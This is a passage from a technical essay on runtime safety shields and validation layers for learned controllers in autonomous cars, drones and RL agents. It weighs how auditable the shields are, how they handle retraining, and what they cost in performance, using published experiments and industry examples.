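Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, describes an "independent onboard validation layer" in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. The layer checks every path the learned driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls it a "hard backstop" but also "AI-based", and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques.

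An auditor could quickly check a written rule that rejects any path requiring more braking than the tyres can provide. If a learned component judges who has right of way, the auditor would have to examine that component and its training data, as with any other network.

It is also unclear how independent the validation layer is. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes one foundation model, a large network adapted to several tasks, that both generates paths and produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on those signals, one perception error could mislead both the learned driver and the layer that checks it. *GURU* notes that nuclear engineers consider faults shared by identical copies of software their main common-cause risk, and guard against them by using different designs. Waymo's model does output objects and road layouts as well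 as a path, which gives a validator specific outputs to check.

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai says purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar. Axios adds that the standards Waymo favours would also benefit Waymo because of its head start.

NVIDIA sells car makers a system that pairs an end-to-end AI stack with a separate, conventional "safety-certified" stack for perception and planning. A diagram from NVIDIA (2025) shows safety guardrails between the two stacks and the car's controls. The guardrails send the end-to-end plan to the controls if it passes validation. Otherwise, they send the conventional stack's fallback plan. This design is close to the Simplex architecture.

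| | Waymo | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| What checks the learned plan | A separate, AI-based validation layer | Safety guardrails |
| What replaces a rejected plan | Not stated in either post | The conventional stack's plan |
| Possible shared weakness | One foundation model may inform both the driver and the check | Both stacks depend on the car's sensors |
| Outside assessment | None described in either post | TÜV SÜD certified the development process and operating system, and TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against UN safety requirements for complex electronics |

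NVIDIA's certificates are useful evidence of how it builds software, but the overview does not report how often the guardrails accept a bad plan. An auditor with full access could measure this at either company by feeding in deliberately bad plans, much as Collins used badly trained networks. At NVIDIA, the auditor could also test the fallback planner on its own.

Without access to the system, outsiders can mainly check crash records. Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is evidence about the whole car and doesn't show how much of the safety comes from the validation layer.

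### Tracing, bounding and explaining a hybrid

An auditor can trace the shield's behaviour to requirements, but not the policy's. Torens and colleagues generate a monitor's code automatically from a short specification, with comments that link the code to the rules it implements. An apparent mistake in their own example shows why this helps. The specification calculates an error in bearing, with the range in metres, as

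arctan(370.4 / (range − 370.4))

but the code printed for it calculates

370.4 / range − arctan(370.4)

At two nautical miles, the specification gives 0.11 radians and the code gives −1.47. The mistake may exist only in the printed example, but anyone can find it by comparing the two lines, which wouldn't work for a wrong weight in a network.

The shield's rules usually cover only the safety requirements. In the altitude controller, an auditor can trace the limit of 500 feet per minute to two lines of code, but whether the aircraft returns to within 50 feet of the selected altitude still depends on the network's 65 weights. A network that always commanded level flight would stay within the limit but never bring the aircraft back to the selected altitude.

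A shield is most useful for limiting behaviour in untested situations, because its guarantee does not depend on the policy. An auditor can check the assumptions behind that guarantee one by one, but cannot do the same with the reasons for a network's behaviour.

The shield's log helps explain past actions, but it is incomplete. It can show that the network proposed a descent of 700 feet per minute and that a written limit reduced this to 500. But suppose a shielded car follows a path that meets every constraint and still passes too close to a cyclist, who falls. The log shows only that the path was permitted, not why the network selected it over other permitted paths.

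The log can also contain only the data that the designers made available. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a monitor can detect a violation only if it has access to the relevant data. Rowanhill and colleagues treat every component of their design except the recorder as supporting safety, so the component investigators would rely on most may get the least assurance.

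### Retraining the policy under the same shield

If a drone maker retrains its altitude network to fly better in winter, it has to test everything again unless the drone has a shield. With a shield, the safety argument concerns the drone, its sensors, the monitor and the recovery function, none of which has changed. Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers do not need to repeat the safety verification when the primary controller changes. ASTM wrote the 2021 edition partly to allow such upgrades with as few changes as possible to the original approval.

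The maker still has to confirm that the new network responds fast enough and stays within the conditions that the shield covers. It should also check how often the shield intervenes. In the earlier example, the network proposed a dangerous action once every 100 hours and the shield missed one in 10 million of them. If retraining raises the rate of dangerous proposals to one an hour, the expected rate of disasters rises from one in a billion hours to one in 10 million hours, even with the same shield. ASTM's 2017 edition treated repeated recoveries in a single mission as a possible sign that the complex function was not working properly. Regulators could go further by setting a maximum intervention rate in advance, much as the FDA's change control plans set pass marks.

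The same reasoning might even cover a policy that keeps learning in flight. An FAA software specialist contributed an example to F3269-21 in which such an autopilot has a shield, with the pilot as a second backup. But the FAA still treats learning in service as a research topic. Cofer said in 2020 that a goal of the standard was for the FAA to agree that a drone's learned functions could evolve without recertifying the vehicle, but did not present this as existing policy.

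If regulators agree, a company that retrains its network every quarter would need a full safety review only when it changed the shield, the sensors or the operating conditions.

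## What does a shield cost in performance?

A company may be able to retrain a shielded policy without repeating the whole safety review, but the shield can also block useful actions. Suppose a delivery robot could make 100 deliveries a day if occasional crashes were acceptable. The best policy that never crashes makes 92. A shield built on a cautious model of the pavement also forbids some safe shortcuts, so the best possible policy with that shield makes 80. The robot's actual policy makes 74 because it never trained with the shield and keeps proposing forbidden shortcuts.

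The shield accounts for only 18 of the 26 lost deliveries. Of these, 12 are lost because its model is too cautious, and 6 because the policy and the shield don't work well together. The other 8 are lost to avoid crashes, and a hand-written policy that never crashed would lose them too. A study that only compares the robot with and without its shield would report a loss of 26 deliveries. Shields can also make training slower or faster, use computing time, and take engineers months to build.

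Two measures describe how much a shield interferes. Permissiveness is the share of actions that the shield allows. The intervention rate is the share of decisions in which it overrides the policy. A shield that allows four of five possible actions has a permissiveness of 80%, but its intervention rate is 100% if the policy always chooses the fifth. An intervention is needless if the blocked action would have been safe. Neither measure gives the loss of performance, because the replacement action may be just as good.

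### A perfect shield adds no cost

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that a good enough shield costs nothing beyond the safety requirement itself. They start from the largest possible safe set, Ω, which contains every state from which the system can avoid failure forever. The safe actions in a state s are

A_safe(s) = the actions whose every possible next state is in Ω

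A perfect shield leaves these actions alone and replaces all others with one of them. The argument then takes two steps.

1. A policy that is already safe proposes only safe actions, so the shield never changes it. The best safe policy is therefore still available.
2. Any policy behind the shield behaves safely, so it can't do better than the best safe policy.

The best result possible with the shield is therefore the best safe result. For the robot, a perfect shield would allow 92 deliveries. A training algorithm that reliably finds the best policy in ordinary problems will also find it with the shield in place, even without information about the shield. In experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, Oh and colleagues saw no safety violations during training, and the final shielded policies matched or outperformed policies without a shield.

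The theorem has demanding conditions. The shield must use the largest safe set, which engineers can rarely calculate for a complicated system. The surroundings must not change over time, training must run for long enough, and the safe set must contain at least one state. On a public road, the safe set may be empty because another driver can always swerve. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that the avoidable loss of performance comes from the shield's errors and the policy's training.

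### What happened in small experiments

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested shields on policies learned only from stored data. They used four tasks, the largest a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The shielded policies performed better than the unshielded ones when the datasets were small, and generally about as well when they were large. In Pacman, the average of the worst ten shielded runs was better than the average of all the unshielded runs at every dataset size.

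That is good evidence that a shield can maintain or even improve performance in small problems. But Galesloot and colleagues chose risk thresholds that worked well with small datasets, which favours the shield when data is limited. A shielded policy can also be safe without being useful. In a task about crossing a frozen lake, the shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal.

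Pranger and Könighofer trained a simulated agent to cross slippery tiles beside lava. They did five runs each with a shield at a 1% risk threshold, a shield at 0.1%, and no shield. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in. In a second task, the agent had to avoid an opponent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

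In these tasks, part of the shield's advantage comes from the scoring. The agent lost a point for falling into lava and gained one for reaching the goal, so a shield that prevented falls also raised the score. A shield would not have this advantage with a taxi policy that was scored only on journey time.

The experiments on ProSh, the method with a learned estimate of future cost, don't isolate the shield's effect on performance, because they don't include ProSh without it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared ProSh with five other methods designed to limit harm, on six simulated robot tasks with three runs each. ProSh was among the safest methods throughout. In the two tasks where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, it earned less reward than two of the other methods, but both exceeded the safety limit.

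### How often shields interfere without need

Heck and colleagues measured both safety and interference. The table gives their results for agents that pursued reward and ignored safety, with a 20% limit on the total risk of a disaster. The strict shield allows no avoidable risk. The second shield limits the extra risk of each decision. The third uses records of past decisions to keep the total risk within the limit.

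| Task | Risk with no shield | Strict shield: actions allowed | Limit per decision: actions allowed (risk) | Limit on total risk: actions allowed (risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 2% | 74% (12.5%) | 97% (12.5%) |
| Battery management | 47.9% | 77% | 100% (47.9%) | 91% (9.7%) |
| Drone delivery, small | 24.0% | 21% | 100% (24.0%) | 66% (20.0%) |
| Drone delivery, large | 91.2% | 16% | 92% (13.9%) | 74% (20.0%) |

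In the corridor, the agent met the limit without a shield, so by that standard no intervention was needed, yet the strict shield blocked 98% of the agent's proposed actions. In the next two tasks, the limit per decision never took effect, and the risk stayed above 20%. In the large drone task, however, the limit per decision was safer than the limit on total risk and allowed more actions. An auditor therefore can't rank shields by type alone and has to test them with the policy they will supervise. The comparison leaves out the reward each blocked action would have earned.

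### The price of avoiding one more disaster

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) reports both reward and disasters. The probabilities in the shield's model are unknown at first. The shield estimates them as the agent explores and updates itself every 1,000 training episodes. The researchers ran every setting 100 times in five simulated tasks.

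In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road where it may slip. Without a shield, it earned 9.57 points and had a disaster in 40.1% of episodes. With the shield, it earned 5.12 points and had no disasters. The score doesn't include a penalty for the disaster itself. The shield lowers the score by 4.45 points and prevents 0.401 disasters per episode, or about 11 points for each disaster prevented, so it is worth using if a disaster is worse than losing 11 points.

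Another task shows how the loss in performance changes as a shield becomes more cautious. The agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in. The shield's lookahead is the number of future steps over which it calculates risk. The last column compares each row with the row above.

| Lookahead | Reward | Episodes with a disaster | Points given up per disaster avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
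| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% | – |
| 6 steps | 24.61 | 47.1% | 11 |
| 25 steps | 22.16 | 21.5% | 10 |
| 50 steps | 19.36 | 13.2% | 34 |
| 100 steps | 8.27 | 4.0% | 121 |
| 200 steps | 1.24 | 1.5% | 281 |

The first large improvement in safety reduces reward only slightly, but the last small one takes away almost all the reward that remains. A single figure for the performance lost to a shield is therefore misleading. A regulator would need the whole table to choose where to stop, and would have to decide, at least implicitly, how much reward to give up to avoid a disaster.

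In a collision-avoidance task, however, lookahead made almost no difference, and 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were still unsafe with the standard setting.

### Why the evidence conflicts

The shields in these experiments helped some policies and held others back, largely because of how much data they had. Cautious shields often calculate with the highest risk that the data leave plausible. Suppose an action has failed in 5% of trials and the limit is 20%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a 95% interval around the observed rate extends in each direction by

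√(ln 40 / 2n)

where n is the number of trials. After 20 trials the margin is 30 percentage points, so the risk could be as high as 35% and the shield blocks the action. After 200 trials the margin is 10 points, the upper limit is about 15%, and the shield allows it. The action was equally safe on both occasions.

A policy that learns from stored data also performs worse when data are scarce. It may choose an action because it happened to go well twice. A shield that blocks poorly understood actions keeps the policy from acting on bad estimates, which probably explains much of the gain that Galesloot and colleagues found with small datasets. With plenty of data, the shield's margins shrink and it blocks few useful actions. Galesloot and colleagues still warn that a shield based on worst cases may block rewarding actions that carry a small risk.

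When a policy learns by exploring, the block can perpetuate itself. If the shield forbids an action after 20 trials, the agent never makes the other 180 trials that would show the action to be acceptable. Brorholt and colleagues found that such a shield could block large parts of a task, even where every action was safe. To prevent this, they made 5% of the agent's actions during training random and exempt from the shield. Without this exemption, agents in two of the tasks learned worse routes.

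That remedy is reasonable in a simulator, but on a public road or in a patient it would switch off the protection one time in twenty. A developer there would have to collect the data some other way or accept a cautious shield. More caution didn't always make the agent safer. In the collision-avoidance task, the cautious shield sometimes kept the agent on a familiar but mediocre route and away from a safer one that it had hardly explored.

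### Does the policy come to depend on its shield?

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents in 88 configurations to measure how a shield affects learning. An ablation study removes one component at a time to measure its effect. They ran theirs partly because they couldn't reproduce the gains that earlier papers reported. Some of those papers had given the shielded agents easier starting positions or tuned settings only for those agents, and almost all the gains disappeared in a fair comparison.

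Hamilton and colleagues used an inverted pendulum and two versions of a spacecraft-docking task. A craft had to approach slowly to dock, and the shield enforced a speed limit that tightened as the craft got closer. The table covers one set of experiments on two-dimensional docking. Each row averages ten agents, tested 100 times each. I calculated the intervention rates from the average number of interventions and the average length of a test.

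| How the agents trained | Docked, shield on | Docked, shield off | Reward, shield on | Reward, shield off | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 60% | 47% | −25.5 | −19.6 | 60% |
| No shield, penalty for speeding | 67% | 68% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.1% |
| Shield | 85% | 83% | −22.5 | −18.3 | 69% |
| Shield, penalty for each intervention | 88% | 89% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.2% |
| Shield, learning from its corrections | 0% | 0% | −38.8 | −22.7 | 100% |

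Penalizing agents for each intervention changed the intervention rate far more than training them with a shield did. Agents that trained with a shield but no penalty docked 85% of the time, but the shield overrode more than two-thirds of their decisions. With a small penalty added, they docked about as often and almost never needed the shield. From the study as a whole, Hamilton and colleagues concluded that a well-designed reward generally mattered more than a shield during training.

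These agents hardly depended on the shield, but others did. With a shield that predicted the path its backup controller would take, agents that had trained without a penalty docked 92% of the time when the shield was on and 34% when it was off. For agents that had trained with a penalty, the rates were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, agents that had trained with the penalty did equally well with the shield on or off. Whether an agent became dependent varied even between training runs with the same settings.

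*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that dependence on a shield isn't a problem if the shield stays on in use, but this holds only while the shield works. When a fault suspends the F-16's automatic recovery system, a trained pilot can keep flying. A network that had learned to depend on its shield would lose much of its competence along with the protection. An auditor should therefore ask for results with the shield off, at least in simulation, even if the manufacturer never intends to fly without it.

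Later work mostly supports training a policy with the same shield it will have in use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports that adding a filter to a policy for a drifting car sped up training and raised the average reward. In the three training episodes it illustrates, the filter made fewer corrections as the policy improved. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and in use so that robots playing a competitive game learn strategies that avoid needless overrides. That filter is learned, so it would be much harder to audit than a written rule.

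*Learning When to Act* (2026) tested policies that choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one. The shield reduced communication, because policies without it needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps. But in a pendulum task with a fixed waiting time, the shield intervened in 80.6% of steps, and the system did no better than a standard linear controller. A high score for a shielded policy may therefore reflect the conventional controller that backs it up. If a manufacturer reports a system's performance without its intervention rate, an auditor can't tell how much the learned policy contributes.

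### Computing time and engineering

The shields needed little computing time in these experiments. Heck and colleagues ran them on one core of a server processor. In the small drone task, the strict shield handled about 2,700 decisions a second, including the time to simulate the task. A shield that revised its permissions between episodes handled about 700, or one every 1.4 milliseconds. That is fast enough for a controller that acts ten times a second, although an aircraft's certified computer may be much slower. The shields also needed up to 500 megabytes of memory, which could be a harder limit than speed in a cockpit or an insulin pump.

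Building the model probably takes more effort than running it. Pranger and Könighofer write that engineers must decide which details matter for safety, write them in a specialised modelling language, and match every observation to a state in the model. Their software does this automatically for simple grid worlds, but it lists every state explicitly, which restricts it to small problems. They don't report how many hours of work it saves.

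### Costs outside the laboratory

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is the best example of a shield that reduces performance very little. It pulls the aircraft up only when a pilot would almost certainly have done so already, and pilots have little reason to fly in the region it forbids. By the early 2020s, the US Air Force credited it with saving more than ten F-16 pilots.

Public sources document the saves better than the nuisance activations, although the rate of nuisance activations largely determines how much a shield reduces performance. Suppose a fleet has one real emergency every 100,000 flight hours. If the system also took over needlessly once every 1,000 hours, pilots would experience 100 nuisance activations for each real emergency, and many would switch it off. A shield against rare events therefore needs an extremely low rate of nuisance activations.

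Formal following distances cost more, because cars need to use the space that the rule protects. The number of cars that a lane can carry in an hour is

3,600 × speed / (gap + length of a car)

At 30 metres per second, with cars 5 metres long, the earlier example's gap of 39.1 metres allows about 2,450 cars an hour. Assuming weaker brakes raises the required gap to 79.1 metres and lowers the flow to about 1,280. A busy motorway lane carries roughly 2,000, so the same rule could leave traffic unaffected or cut the lane's capacity by more than a third, depending on the braking assumption. These figures apply only if every car follows the rule and nobody changes lanes. In mixed traffic, other drivers would move into a 79-metre gap, and the shielded car would have to slow down each time.

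Control-IQ's insulin dose limits didn't prevent a good result in its main trial. But no group used the same software without the limits, so the trial can't show whether higher limits would have brought glucose down sooner.

Trading firms could measure the cost of their limits fairly easily. Suppose a price collar blocks a purchase of 40,000 shares when the price rises for a genuine reason. If the price climbs another €0.20 before someone adjusts the limit, the block costs the client €8,000. A firm that records every blocked order can add up these losses and compare them with the errors the limit caught. A single error can cost far more than many needless blocks combined, as Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million shows.

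Waymo's low rate of serious-injury crashes shows that a learned driver with a separate validation layer can perform well, but not how much each contributes. If the driver proposed a dangerous path every 10,000 kilometres and the layer missed one in 1,000, one dangerous path would get through every 10 million kilometres. The result would be the same if the driver proposed one every 100,000 kilometres and the layer missed one in 100. Crash statistics also omit most of the ways a shield might reduce performance. For example, the layer could make every trip two minutes longer by braking for harmless objects without changing the crash rate.

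### A comparison that would measure the cost

To isolate a shield's effect on performance, testers would run the same learned policy in the same situations with the shield active and with the shield only recording what it would have done. They would repeat this with a policy trained with the shield active, and compare the results with those of the best hand-written policy that meets the same safety requirement. For dangerous situations, they would need a simulator or a test track.

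Some of a shield's effect on performance could be measured safely in service by randomly assigning vehicles to two shield settings that have both passed review. Delay is much easier to measure than safety. If trip times on comparable routes typically vary by six minutes, detecting an average difference of 15 seconds takes about 9,200 trips with each setting (16 × (360/15)²). A large robotaxi fleet makes more trips than that in a day. No manufacturer appears to have published such a comparison for a certified product.
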